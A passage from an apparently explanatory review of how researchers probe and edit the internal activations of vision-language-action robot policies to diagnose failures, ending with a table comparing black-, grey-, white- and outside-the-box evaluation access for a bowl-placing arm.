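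Grant and colleagues made a more drastic change by recording π0.5's activations during one task, then writing them into the network while it was given a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs, the arm followed the recorded task's path. A real arm did the recorded task in 44 of 52 runs with the recorded activations and in none of 49 runs without them. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the old position all 50 times.

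One paper's experiment doesn't quite support its conclusion that the network stores movements tied to fixed places, which would explain why VLAs fail when objects move. At every step, the experiment overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that produce the movement with a recording from an earlier run. Very little information about the new scene can get past those layers, so one would expect the arm to repeat the old path even if it normally follows what it sees closely. Without the recording, the same policy did go to the object's new position.

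Grant and colleagues' results about instructions are more informative. A simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction a policy had received, such as correct, blank or negated, from the late layers with over 99% accuracy. This held even where the instruction had little effect on behaviour, so information about the instruction does get into the network. They also gave the policies a blank instruction and edited the activations where the instruction would have been. In four of the five VLAs, this restored the choice of task, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. This is good evidence of where those networks represent the goal, which rollouts alone could not have provided.

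A similar study of the bowl arm could show whether its policy detects that the plate is missing. It would not necessarily show whether the policy uses that information, because, as Mahato and Ren stress, a classifier can find information that plays no part in the behaviour. Changing activations tests their effect, but it can put the network into states it never reaches by itself. In one layer that Grant and colleagues overwrote, only 0.4% of the new activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. Researchers' labels for neurons are also uncertain. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between tasks. A change can also have the intended effect but interfere with the task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a fixed change raised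 the arm's height but didn't achieve a high success rate.

None of these methods can yet show that a VLA has no undiscovered failures. They also depend on testing the robot's behavior, because SAFE needs failed runs to learn from and a rollout is needed to see the effect of any change to the activations. Activations can also help with testing. Zhao and colleagues used them to keep their search for failures varied.

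The levels of access overlap somewhat. Casper and colleagues count retraining a model as white-box access, for instance, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. For the bowl arm, the division looks roughly like this:

| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and behaviour | Can the arm fail this way? How often, in situations like those tested? Does it need the words or the wrist camera? | Why it fails, and whether an untested trigger exists |
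| Grey-box: error logs, some activations | Did the network or the surrounding software cause the freeze? Does the network register the missing plate? | Whether the policy uses what it registers |
| White-box: everything in the network, with the ability to change it | Which layers does the choice of destination depend on? Which small changes to the picture make failure likelier? | Whether other failures remain |
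| Outside-the-box: training data, documents, the maker's tests | Did training include any scene without a plate? What has the maker already tested? | What the arm does on this particular bench |
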